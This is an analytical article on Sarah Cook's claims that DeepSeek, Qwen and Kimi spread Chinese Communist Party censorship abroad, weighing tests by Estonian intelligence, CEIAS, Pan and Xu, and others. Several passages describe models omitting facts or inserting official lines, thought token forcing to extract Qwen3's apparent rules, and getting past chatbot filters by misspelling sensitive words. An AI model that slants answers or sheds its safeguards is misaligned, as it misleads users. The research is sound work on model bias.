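# Sarah Cook on DeepSeek's censorship and the global spread of Chinese AI models

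## Who is Sarah Cook, and what has she written about DeepSeek?

Sarah Cook is an independent researcher who writes about censorship, surveillance and foreign influence by China's ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Until 2023 she directed research on China, Hong Kong and Taiwan at Freedom House, a US non-profit that monitors human rights and civil liberties. In several texts from early 2026, she argued that Chinese AI models, including those of the company DeepSeek, spread the party's restrictions on speech to users and software developers in other countries, and that democracies should respond. She calls these restrictions "content controls", meaning built-in limits and slants that make a model refuse, omit or reshape answers in line with CCP policy. Most of her evidence comes from tests by other researchers. She combines their results and draws political conclusions from them.

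### From Chinese media to Chinese models

Cook has followed media and internet freedom in China since 2007, according to The China Project's *Beijing's global media influence machine*, an interview from her time at Freedom House, her former employer. Earlier, according to her Freedom House profile, *Sarah Cook*, she earned master's degrees in politics and international law in London as a Marshall Scholar, co-edited the English translation of a memoir by the Chinese rights lawyer Gao Zhisheng, and twice went to the United Nations Human Rights Commission in Geneva as a delegate for a group working on religious freedom in China.

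At Freedom House she ran the *China Media Bulletin*, a monthly digest in English and Chinese, and wrote four special reports. *The Politburo's Predicament* (2015) and *The Battle for China's Spirit* (2017) dealt with repression inside China. *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship* (2013) and *Beijing's Global Megaphone* (2020) covered the Chinese Communist Party's media controls abroad. By March 2023 she was a senior advisor, according to the *Sarah Cook Bio* (2023) from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). She had also led a larger Freedom House project on Beijing's media influence and written the global essays for its 2022 report.

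That report covered 30 countries. In Democracy Paradox's podcast interview *Sarah Cook on China's Expanding Global Media Influence* (2022), the host said the report describes how Beijing uses its economic weight to suppress unfavourable coverage and intimidate journalists abroad, until many of Beijing's critics begin to censor themselves. Cook's magazine columns from the same period, listed in The Diplomat's *Sarah Cook*, also describe covert tactics. In May 2020 she wrote that the coronavirus crisis was speeding up Beijing's shift toward "covert, Russian-style tactics", and in March 2021 she wrote that its disinformation networks on global social media were surviving takedowns and gaining real followers.

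AI models fit this line of research because people now ask chatbots questions they used to take to a newspaper or a search engine. The Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, a Swedish-funded study on which Cook later relied, starts from the same observation that much of the world has depended on search engines such as Google for decades, and that generative AI could take over that role. An important difference from her earlier subject is that shaping a foreign newspaper's coverage requires owning, paying or frightening the newspaper, while a model's developer can shape its answers in training, before the product leaves China.

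On 31 August 2024 Cook started a newsletter, UnderReported China. In *Welcome to UnderReported China*, Cook (2024) promised her own analysis and new research by others "that may not be receiving the attention it deserves". Her first issue assessed the risk of Chinese disinformation before the US elections that November. By spring 2026 the newsletter had more than 1,500 subscribers, according to her note in Reletter's directory entry, *UnderReported China*. Her later articles on AI models follow the launch post's plan and consist largely of other people's findings with her commentary.

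### DeepSeek's release and the first reports of censorship

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company little known outside the industry, released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Until then, some observers had expected censorship to hold Chinese models back. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* describes how Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese search company Baidu, answered some prompts by telling the user to "talk about something else" or by restarting the chat window. One Chinese developer suspected at the time that Ernie might soon be suspended, because it was so hard to build moderation thorough enough to satisfy the authorities. Xu Chenggang, a China scholar at Stanford University, predicted that Chinese models were unlikely to approach ChatGPT's level.

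R1 upset that expectation within a week. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune that by 27 January the DeepSeek app had replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store, and that markets were in turmoil over a rival that needed far less spending on computing infrastructure.

Reports of censorship arrived just as fast. R1 shows users its chain of reasoning before it answers. On 23 January the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted a passage of this reasoning, which Jon Keegan had seen, about Xinjiang, the region where China has repressed the Uyghur minority. The passage included the line "Avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant." Meyer reported that when asked in the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 began to type out an account of the 1989 massacre, but then a stock apology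 replaced the text. The same thing also happened with a question about the Uyghurs.

On 28 January the news site Hong Kong Free Press published its own test questions for DeepSeek, which appear in edited form in Global Voices' *‘Let's talk about something else’* (2025). The site found that DeepSeek's answers on the 2019 Hong Kong protests and Taiwan's status echoed Beijing's line. Michael Caster of the free-expression group Article 19 told Meyer that the level of control matched that seen in Ernie a year earlier. But now millions of people outside China were using a product that followed Chinese rules.

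### The hosted app and the downloaded model

R1 is an open-weight model, though Cook and many of her sources call it "open-source". Open-weight means that anyone can download, run and modify the model's trained parameters, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output. "Using DeepSeek" can therefore mean at least two quite different things.

When someone uses the app or website, their question goes to servers that the company controls. The company can add standing instructions to the question and run separate software that checks the answer and removes it. Someone who downloads the model runs it on their own machine without the company's filter, but the parameters still contain whatever training put into them.

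The vanishing answers point to a filter of the first kind, because the model had already produced the forbidden paragraphs when something deleted them. When Meyer ran a small version on a laptop, it answered questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. It also gave information about Xi Jinping, China's leader, which the app had refused to do. It would not say whether Xi had done any bad things, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. The test provides only limited evidence about the full R1, which is too large for a consumer laptop. The small versions are Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, to which DeepSeek transferred some of R1's abilities, so their answers may owe more to those original models than to the absence of a filter.

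Studies also found restrictions in R1's own parameters. Promptfoo, a Silicon Valley security firm, concluded in January 2025 that CCP policy "is reflected even in the open-source model", The Washington Times (2025) reported. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), published by CEIAS, an institute for Asian studies in Bratislava, cites a later study called R1dacted, whose researchers ran R1 locally and found censorship in the model itself as well as in the product around it.

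Much of Cook's argument depends on this point. Developers often take an existing model, the base model, and use it to build an application or a modified version, called a derivative model. Restrictions in the base model's parameters can remain in these later products, unlike a filter on DeepSeek's servers. Cook calls this "carry-over". To remove the restrictions, a developer has to retrain the model, which means training the finished model further to change its behaviour.

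Many people reach Chinese models by a third route, through another company's servers. CEIAS warns that the same prompt can produce different output through chat interfaces, direct connections and intermediaries, since hosts may run different variants or add their own instructions. A finding about "DeepSeek" is therefore about one version, reached in one way, and claims that leave out these details warrant caution.

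### What Chinese rules require

The restrictions stem from regulations introduced in 2023 by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which must approve public AI services in the country. These Interim Measures for generative AI require providers to "uphold core socialist values" and bar their models from producing content that, among other things, endangers national security or undermines national unity. Those phrases are vague, but technical standards from 2024 and 2025 turn them into a test that a company can pass or fail.

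In the test CEIAS describes, a provider submits a set of 2,000 questions covering several categories of risk, including violations of core socialist values, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. The model must respond acceptably to at least 90 per cent of the set, either by refusing or by answering within state-approved boundaries. It must also refuse no more than 5 per cent of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. These lists are not public, but CEIAS thinks they most likely include the names of top leaders and terms such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. Providers register with the CAC before any public launch, and 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025.

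The 5 per cent ceiling should stop companies from refusing everything that sounds political, but CEIAS doubts that it does, because the companies most likely write the harmless questions themselves. A model can pass while refusing innocent questions that touch on a sensitive subject, so the safest choice for a developer is to have the model refuse or give the official line when in doubt.

The duty to register applies to models launched to the public. *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), a summary of an East Asia Forum article by the Indian news agency IANS, likewise describes the rules as binding "any public-facing model". Cook has put it more broadly, writing that every model needs CAC approval to function inside China. The difference matters little for DeepSeek, which runs a public chatbot, but it matters more for explaining how Chinese law affects foreign users,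 which none of these provisions spells out. The most likely link is commercial, since a company that has trained a model to pass the test at home has little reason to train a second one for export.

### Her texts on AI, 2025 to 2026

Cook wrote about AI before she wrote at any length about DeepSeek. Her September 2025 article in The Diplomat, *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, describes covert operations in which people linked to the Chinese state use AI tools to spread propaganda under false names. It draws on reports by OpenAI, Meta and the social media analysts Graphika, and on an essay by two Vanderbilt University professors about leaked documents from the Chinese firm GoLaxy. Graphika had found 11 fake news sites that ran AI-written summaries of Chinese state television stories in four languages. OpenAI had disrupted four operations whose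 members used ChatGPT. Some wrote comments with it, others asked it for code to collect personal data from social networks, and one user had it draft a performance review of the operation. Cook also reported that most of these campaigns had reached few people.

That article mentions DeepSeek once. Cook writes that China-based companies with apps such as DeepSeek and TikTok have even less incentive than Western companies to disrupt CCP-linked campaigns, and face a higher risk of reprisals if they do. Her point is about who polices misuse, not what DeepSeek tells ordinary users.

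Evidence of covert operations does little to support Cook's later claims about the models themselves, although both subjects involve China, AI and propaganda. In a covert operation, someone writes prompts for a purpose and can use a tool from any country; in the OpenAI cases it was American. Content controls need no operator, because the model's training shapes the reply even when a student asks a question in good faith. OpenAI can close a propagandist's account, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

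At the end of 2025, she published a recap of China's foreign information influence in The Diplomat. According to the article's subheading, the playing field "appears tilted in the CCP's favor" amid weaker Western countermeasures. Her fullest available statements on DeepSeek are all from 2026.

The earliest is *China's DeepSeek*, in UnderReported China. It was prompted by a Wall Street Journal podcast episode of 18 January 2026 and evidently appeared before 10 February, when Estonia's foreign intelligence service released a report that Cook added as an update. According to the episode, DeepSeek was now the default chatbot on Huawei phones, including those sold outside China. Cook wrote that this raised significant concerns "if true", and looked for data. Most of the post is about DeepSeek's reach. She compared Microsoft's map of its market share with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom.

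Cook said DeepSeek's filtered answers "could subtly normalize CCP-aligned perspectives" if the model reached people without being retrained. She also granted that DeepSeek's rise reflected genuine innovation. Her remarks on Huawei have the clearest connection to her older work. She argued that the company's existing foothold in foreign markets speeds the adoption of newer tools that Beijing favours.

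On 27 February 2026, the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) published an article in which Cook brought together three recent European assessments: the Estonian report, an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome, and the Swedish-funded study by researchers at the China Media Project. Her January post had covered only DeepSeek, but this article also covered Qwen and Kimi, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. It added Russia's war against Ukraine to the list of affected subjects, which had previously consisted of topics long censored in China, and introduced the argument about carry-over into applications. Cook wrote that "these patterns are not accidental" and pointed to the approval that Chinese models need at home.

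The longer version, *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, followed soon after in UnderReported China, probably in March. Cook gives much of the credit to the researchers behind the original studies. She names the CAC, explains its role, and covers more of the complications, such as that answers vary with the language of the question and the release of the model, and that Kimi behaved differently online and as a download. The heading over her account of the regulations, that the patterns "reflect deliberate PRC policy choices", is firmer than the wording in CEPA. The Interim Measures support that claim for services inside China. For her further claim that Beijing also wants this effect abroad, she relies on what Chinese officials and scholars have said about using AI to gain "discourse power", meaning influence over how the world talks about China and its concerns.

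## What do Chinese models censor or distort, and is Cook right about it?

Cook's central claim about content is that the controls in Chinese models cover much more than the subjects Beijing has long censored at home. Most earlier tests asked about those subjects: the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Taiwan, Hong Kong, and the repression of Uyghurs, Tibetans and the spiritual movement Falun Gong. In UnderReported China, Cook argues that the controls also affect topics "essential to national security and public safety", chiefly Russia's war against Ukraine and the safety of Chinese technology. The evidence of censorship on the older subjects is strong, and there is good evidence that some models insert Beijing's positions into answers about other countries. It is much less clear that, as Cook suggests, anyone in Beijing chose those topics.

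A model can refuse a question, or answer it but leave out important facts. It can also adopt official wording or add an unrequested statement of China's position. Users notice refusals, and researchers can count them fairly easily. Omissions are harder to detect because a fluent answer gives no sign that something is missing.

Cook also lists two findings under this claim that fit it poorly. The first is that users can easily trick Chinese models into giving instructions for making weapons or fentanyl, which is a safety problem caused by too few restrictions. The second comes from a test by the security company CrowdStrike. According to CEIAS, DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, and politically sensitive context, such as a mention of Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe flaws by up to 50 per cent. The political context affected the quality of the code rather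 than what a user can learn about the world.

### Estonia's questions and the Bucha answer

Cook's main example is Bucha, the Ukrainian town where Russian troops massacred civilians in March 2022. DeepSeek's full reply appears in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026), a chapter of the agency's annual report. The reply begins with the reports and images of civilian casualties that emerged after Russian troops withdrew. It then mentions investigations by Ukraine, the United Nations and the International Criminal Court, and many states' calls for accountability. According to the third paragraph, China "has consistently supported peace and dialogue" and wants objective investigations into "all alleged atrocities". The last paragraph is advice to rely on verified information.

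Little of this is false, but the reply omits who killed the civilians. The question had not mentioned China. When the testers asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer. Cook fairly calls the first reply vague, but she leaves out the later refusal, which is stronger evidence because a vague answer might just be a poor one.

The agency estimated that China's official talking points made up about 80 per cent of DeepSeek's reply to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine. In an answer about the fighting in Donbas, DeepSeek wrote "we believe" when setting out Beijing's view of European security. The agency took this as proof that DeepSeek copies text from government statements, but a model trained on many such statements could also produce the phrase without copying any one of them.

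The questions closest to Estonia's security were about its relations with China. In 2023 Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law, a claim that would cover Estonia. DeepSeek often refused to discuss the remark in either English or Chinese. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it described relations as mutually beneficial and mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave specific examples. DeepSeek was more neutral about older events, such as the restoration of Estonian independence in 1991.

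Asked whether Chinese technology is safe, DeepSeek answered "Yes" and praised China's regulations and its commitment to protecting user data. The agency noted that the answer left out Chinese hacking groups and Westerners recruited by Chinese intelligence. Cook lists slightly different omissions: hacking, cyber-espionage and "transnational repression", meaning a state's pursuit of critics abroad. The Estonian chapter does not mention transnational repression. Cook also writes that DeepSeek occasionally cited Russian state positions, but the answers printed in the chapter contain only Chinese ones.

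A larger weakness is that the agency does not say which version of DeepSeek it tested, how many questions it asked or how often it repeated them, so readers cannot tell whether the printed answers were typical or the worst of many. The agency also concludes that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West. Chatbot answers alone cannot establish that aim, though the agency may have other grounds for its conclusion.

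An earlier test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gives some support to the Bucha result. Eunews reported that when NewsGuard asked R1 about Bucha, the answer repeated the words of Chinese officials. But the Policy Genome audit, which Cook cites alongside the Estonian report, also included a question on Bucha, and DeepSeek did much better on it in two of three languages.

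### Seven questions in three languages

Ihor Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, put seven questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex. He asked them in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Each question dealt with a standard theme of Russian disinformation, such as who provoked the war, whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre, or whether Ukraine housed secret bioweapons laboratories.

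DeepSeek was entirely accurate in English and Ukrainian, according to Samokhodskyi (2026) in *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, but Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *Russia's war in Ukraine* only that most answers in those languages were fully or partially accurate. In Russian, DeepSeek endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 29 per cent of cases and gave misleading facts in 14 per cent. It called Ukraine's Maidan revolution a "coup" and described the invasion as a "special military operation" for "denazification".

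There were seven questions, so those percentages represent two answers and one answer. Cook's phrase "several Russian-language responses" is therefore accurate, but it refers to about three replies, and changing one would move the rate by 14 points. Alice endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers. The four American models never endorsed it outright, but in 5 to 19 per cent of cases they presented established facts as a matter of perspective.

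The Russian answers may also have a cause other than Chinese censorship, a possibility Cook does not address. "Denazification" is Moscow's term for its war aims, and nothing in the audit connects its appearance in DeepSeek's answers to Chinese censorship rules. Samokhodskyi suggests that a multilingual model may draw on largely separate bodies of text in each language, so that Russian state media affect its Russian answers most. The American models avoided such endorsements in Russian, so their developers may have used different data or corrected the problem in later training. Either difference could explain DeepSeek's answers without an instruction from Beijing. Samokhodskyi's method note for the project, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, rules out using the audit "to prove intent or infer causality". Cook goes further than this allows when she cites the audit as evidence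 of embedded CCP controls.

### The instructions that Qwen3 wrote out

Cook's most direct evidence that developers trained a slant into a model comes from Alibaba's Qwen3. In China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026), researcher Alex Colville asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. Its answer was that the global community increasingly viewed China positively, and it listed only achievements. Pew Research Center polls show broadly negative views of China across the world, though they have recently improved.

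Colville then used a technique called thought token forcing, in which the tester writes the first words of the reasoning a model produces before its answer, and the model continues from there. Colville's opening referred to "my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with the start of a numbered list. Qwen3 completed the list with five rules, which included keeping the answer positive and constructive, focusing on China's achievements, and avoiding negative or critical statements. The list stayed the same over repeated runs.

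The lists for the United States, Kenya and Belgium instead included instructions to use neutral and objective language. Those for Kenya and Belgium also had a rule to avoid political or sensitive topics. The American list lacked that rule but included a warning against phrases that readers might take as political statements. When Colville narrowed the question to human rights, the Chinese list gained a rule against direct references to Western countries or their standards. The lists for other countries included instructions to cover both positives and negatives.

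Cook writes that Qwen3 "followed five internal principles" and "was instructed" to stay neutral on the other countries, as if the lists were leaked documents. A language model continues text plausibly, so an opening that presupposes rules and ends in "1:" will tend to produce rules, whether or not any developer wrote them. Repetition shows that the output is stable, but not that it describes the training accurately. China Media Project itself cautions that the method is still being tested and that much remains unknown.

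The comparison between countries is more informative than the wording of any list. When Colville changed only the country in the opening, the model moved from praise to neutrality, so something in its training must connect China with favourable treatment. Its one-sided answer about China's reputation, given without any forced reasoning, supports the same conclusion. Neither result identifies who made that choice. A smaller problem is that Cook's article for CEPA puts a condensed paraphrase of the Chinese rules in quotation marks, though her longer version quotes them exactly.

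### Larger tests

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton report a much larger test in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Cook does not cite it in these articles. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They planned 100 separate conversations with each model but could not complete that many with Baidu's Ernie Bot. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent.

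Pan and Xu also measured how often a response was "completely inaccurate", meaning that it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22 per cent. The American models in this comparison ranged from 6 to 10 per cent, and two of the Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were at about 8 per cent. Some of the Chinese models' errors were inventions, such as a description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Other responses omitted the central fact, such as an answer about internet censorship in China that described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" but did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites.

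Pan and Xu tested whether weaker technology could explain the gap by looking separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as China's charity law. Chinese and American models differed much less on these questions. They also noted that ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, though its academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate. Pan and Xu state that their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals. Still, the results make the main alternatives, such as poor engineering or different customers, hard to accept as the whole explanation.

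This confirms the part of Cook's case that she treats as already known. According to the supplement by Pan and Xu, BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements most often, followed by ethnic issues and protests, then religion and sovereignty. The other Chinese models showed a similar pattern. The questions date from June 2023, and none asks about Ukraine or European security. The closest thing to censorship spilling over into other topics is an anecdote in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice on the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

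CEIAS, inspired by the Estonian report, tested the wider claim in April 2026. It put the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan to four Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. Claude, an American model, scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far content about China had displaced content about the country in question. In English, 551 answers, about one in ten, scored 2 or 3. On politically sensitive topics, the share was about one in three for Kimi and one in four for DeepSeek. When asked how Australia views the international order, for example, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then discussed the leadership of the Communist Party of China.

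The topic of a question triggered these answers, whatever the country's relationship with China. Questions about human rights, political opposition and sovereignty often triggered them, while questions about alliances and most technological subjects did not. This pattern only partly matches the security topics that Cook emphasises, but it is still the best support for her view that the effects go well beyond Chinese domestic affairs. CEIAS asked each model each question once per language, and reached the models through an intermediary that may have altered their behaviour. Its scale also counted only insertions about China, so an answer that repeated Kremlin propaganda or left out who was responsible for a massacre could still score 0.

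These results can change with the language of the question. When CEIAS repeated its test in Mandarin, the share of answers scoring 2 or 3 on the ten most affected topics rose from 24 to 59 per cent. DeepSeek's share rose from 35 to 75 per cent, while Qwen's stayed at about 14 per cent. An earlier test of Qwen found the opposite pattern. In China Media Project's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (2025), Colville asked a version of Qwen3 three times each in English, Chinese and Danish whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers discussed the question at length, while the English ones repeated official lines and blamed misinformation and smears. Colville suggested that Beijing might see English speakers as a priority target, but nine answers to one question are too few to support that.

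Product updates also make the results hard to compare. Pan and Xu's DeepSeek results come from 2025, CEIAS tested a later release, and the version used in the Estonian test is unknown. None of these studies asked successive releases of one model the same questions, so a difference between two results may reflect a new model, a new filter or a different question.

### Data, tuning and filters

A model's answers can become slanted at several stages, and it matters which one is responsible. Developers first train a model on a huge collection of text. Chinese censors have removed many accounts of protests from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remains will have less information about them, even if its developer has no political aim. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding preferred answers, which can teach it to refuse questions or repeat the official line. Finally,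 the company or person hosting the model can run a filter on their servers.

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, examined this last stage. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the University of California, Berkeley, tested the web versions of DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Baidu's chatbot and ByteDance's Doubao. In March 2025 they sent each service 80 sensitive questions five times, in English and in two written forms of Chinese. They decrypted the traffic between the service and their own computer, which let them see text that didn't stay on the user's screen.

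They found blocks at three stages: before the service processed the question, after it had searched the web, and while it was sending the answer. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 80 English questions at least once, Baidu's chatbot 59 and Doubao only 3. Blocks on the question itself were very consistent, but of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question, only 29 recurred in all five runs. When the team asked Qwen who leads China, the service sent an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a content security warning.

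A filter had removed the model's output, as with the vanishing answers in DeepSeek's app. The team could also get past every input and output filter by misspelling sensitive words or asking the model to use substitutes, which would not work if the model lacked the knowledge. A downloaded model does not include such a filter, so tests of what an app displays are weak evidence for Cook's argument about models that developers build on. Pan and Xu connected to the models directly instead of through the consumer apps, so their results are more relevant, although a direct connection can also have filters.

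### Self-censorship and Western models

In *China's DeepSeek illustrates how AI is shaping our political norms*, Ruairidh Brown, a political theorist in Lisbon who used to teach in China, argues that DeepSeek censors itself, and he objects to calling it a censorship tool. On his account, the party signals vaguely that some subjects are sensitive, and people then avoid more than it requires. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, a bookshop in Ningbo stopped selling books on Scottish history for fear that readers might connect them with separatism, though no official had banned the subject.

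This helps explain how controls can spread to subjects Beijing never listed. A model trained to be cautious under China's vague rules may treat a question about human rights in Estonia like one about human rights in China. If that happened, Cook's claim, in a heading, that the patterns "reflect deliberate PRC policy choices" is too strong for the new topics. The state chose to make companies responsible for political content, but it may not have chosen the effect on questions about Estonia.

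Brown's distinction does less to excuse the result, since the user loses the same information either way. Chinese law requires providers to restrict political content, and Pan and Xu count such restrictions as censorship even when a company carries them out. Brown's own example also fits self-censorship badly. DeepSeek's model gives a balanced answer on Taiwan's sovereignty, and the company's filter then removes it, as the NDSS study shows.

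Brown adds that ChatGPT also restricts itself, since in a class exercise it agreed to play Donald Trump but refused or set conditions when asked to play Adolf Hitler. Every developer sets limits, but declining to glorify Hitler is different from withholding the basic facts of a massacre. ChatGPT's explanation that it had made its own "normative and ethical choice" is also no better evidence than Qwen3's list of rules.

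Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) pose a harder problem for Cook. Their *Nature* study, *State media control influences large language models*, found that government control of the media affects the answers of models, including those made in the United States, through their training data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that the researchers found more than three million documents with traces of Chinese state-coordinated media in a public training collection. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news items, and the new version gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time.

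The researchers could not repeat that experiment on commercial models, so they asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 per cent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus. The audits date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, later found that newer models complete distinctive state-media phrases substantially more often.

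Favourable wording alone therefore does not show that a Chinese developer tuned a model to please the party. American companies' models have produced some of it without their developers having any such aim, and part of what Cook attributes to content controls may also come from training data. But the study compares each commercial model's Chinese answers with its own English ones, so it does not show that GPT-4o is as favourable to Beijing as DeepSeek. Training data also explains refusals poorly, since DeepSeek refused more than a third of Pan and Xu's questions and GPT-4o refused none.

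## How do Chinese models reach foreign users and developers, and what follows?

How much these slants matter depends partly on how many people encounter them. Cook worries about people using DeepSeek's own app and about products that developers have built on Chinese models, which users may not recognise as Chinese. The usage data support her concern about developers more strongly than her concern about ordinary users, since DeepSeek's own chatbot is a minor product in most democracies. She also makes claims about public opinion and elections, which these data don't measure.

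### DeepSeek's share by country

Cook's figures on direct use come from *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, a Microsoft report of 8 January 2026 that includes a shaded map of DeepSeek's market share. Microsoft labelled only some countries, so Cook estimated the others' shares from the shading. She also added each country's Freedom House rating (Free, Partly Free or Not Free). The table shows the countries she names in UnderReported China, with exact shares where she gives them.

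| DeepSeek's share | Not Free | Partly Free | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | China (89%), Belarus (56%), Cuba (49%), Russia (43%), Iran (25%), Syria (23%), Afghanistan, Myanmar | | |
| 16–20% | Ethiopia (18%), Zimbabwe (17%), Yemen, Iraq | | |
| 11–15% | Uganda, Niger, Tanzania, Angola, Venezuela, Laos | Kenya, Zambia, Malawi, Mozambique | South Africa |
| 6–10% | Vietnam, Algeria, Rwanda | Nigeria, Senegal, Indonesia, Philippines, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Jordan, Colombia, Peru | Ghana, Botswana, Namibia, Spain, Canada |

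Cook counted 57 countries where DeepSeek's share is 6 per cent or more, and Freedom House rates 26 of them Free or Partly Free. So DeepSeek's reach extends beyond autocracies, as she says. But 14 of the 19 Free or Partly Free countries she names are in the lowest band, where misjudging a shade slightly could add a country to the count or remove one. Every country she names above 15 per cent is Not Free. Cook notes that people in several of these countries have limited access to Western technology, so a high share may mean only that DeepSeek has few competitors there.

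Cook also calls the figures both "market share" and "penetration", which are different measures. Eighteen per cent of Ethiopia's population would be millions of people, but 18 per cent of its chatbot use could represent very few, because most Ethiopians may not use chatbots. Microsoft is also not neutral, because it sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek's, although ChinaFile notes that it began offering R1 to its cloud customers soon after the release.

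### Huawei phones

Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's spread to its free and open availability and to partnerships, including promotions with Huawei in Africa. It estimates that people in sub-Saharan Africa use DeepSeek at two to four times the global average rate. Cook first heard of DeepSeek's link to Huawei phones on the Wall Street Journal podcast. The clearest public reference she found was an Associated Press article, which said only that in many places DeepSeek's prevalence "correlated with" its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei.

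Such a correlation could easily arise even if the default setting had no effect. Huawei sells well where buyers have little money and where American companies are weak or absent, and a free chatbot would do well in the same places. Huawei's share of the region's mobile devices, which Cook puts at "at least 6 percent", also seems too small to explain DeepSeek shares of 11 to 18 per cent by itself. It could do so only if Huawei's share is much higher in those countries, or if its customers use chatbots far more than other people do. A better test would compare DeepSeek use between Huawei owners and other phone owners in the same country, or before and after the default changed.

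Xiaomi and Oppo, two Chinese brands with much larger global sales than Huawei, appear to favour Google's Gemini on phones they sell abroad and use DeepSeek inside China. Cook describes them as more cautious than Huawei. A commercial explanation is at least as likely, because US sanctions have cut new Huawei phones off from Google's services since 2019, while Xiaomi and Oppo still sell phones with Google's software abroad. Whatever the reason, their choice limits how many foreign users DeepSeek reaches through Chinese phones, and it counts against the idea that Chinese phone makers generally promote Chinese AI abroad.

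### What developers build on

On developers' use of Chinese models, Cook relies mainly on *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Alex Colville and three colleagues at the China Media Project, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. Much of its usage data comes from Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models. In the first half of 2025, 39 per cent of the models that developers made there by further training an existing model were based on Alibaba's Qwen family. One version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers used it to build over 2,800 models. *Guided Intelligence* mentions a Brazilian legal research platform and a chatbot for Ugandan languages among the results. These examples illustrate Qwen's spread, but the study reports no test of either product, so they don't show whether Qwen's content controls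 carried over.

The researchers looked for the controls by questioning models from ten companies, some Chinese and some foreign firms building on Chinese models. They mostly ran the models outside the companies' own websites, which removed the website filters. They opened a fresh chat for each question, and if they had reasonable doubts about the first answer, they asked the question three times. They looked for two kinds of slant. "Hard propaganda" is a short, firm statement of the official line in official phrases. "Soft propaganda" looks like a normal chatbot answer but plays down criticism or presents it as bias.

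None of the ten companies' models was completely free of such guidance, but a few slanted answers are enough to fail that standard. The study is qualitative and gives no overall rate for each model. It also lacks an American baseline, since all ten companies' models had a Chinese link. That matters because the *Nature* study found evidence that Chinese state media affects American models too.

The amount of guidance varied greatly, even between models from the same company. R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, had almost none, while the May 2025 update of R1 had some of the most. Qwen2.5, which had the 9.5 million downloads, discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages and at first seemed almost free of controls, but it followed the party line on human rights in Tibet and on religious freedom. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, but it had only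 1.29 million downloads in the same two months. So the download figures that make carry-over look most alarming are for a model with relatively light controls.

Two tests of finished products give more direct evidence that Beijing's positions carry over into products built on Chinese models. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant of 100 million yen to develop AI models, builds on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about abuses in Xinjiang, its model briefly listed the allegations and added Beijing's denials. In one reply it named Alibaba Cloud as its developer and wrote, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government." It also described the disputed Senkaku Islands as Chinese territory since ancient times, but only when the question included their Chinese name, Diaoyu.

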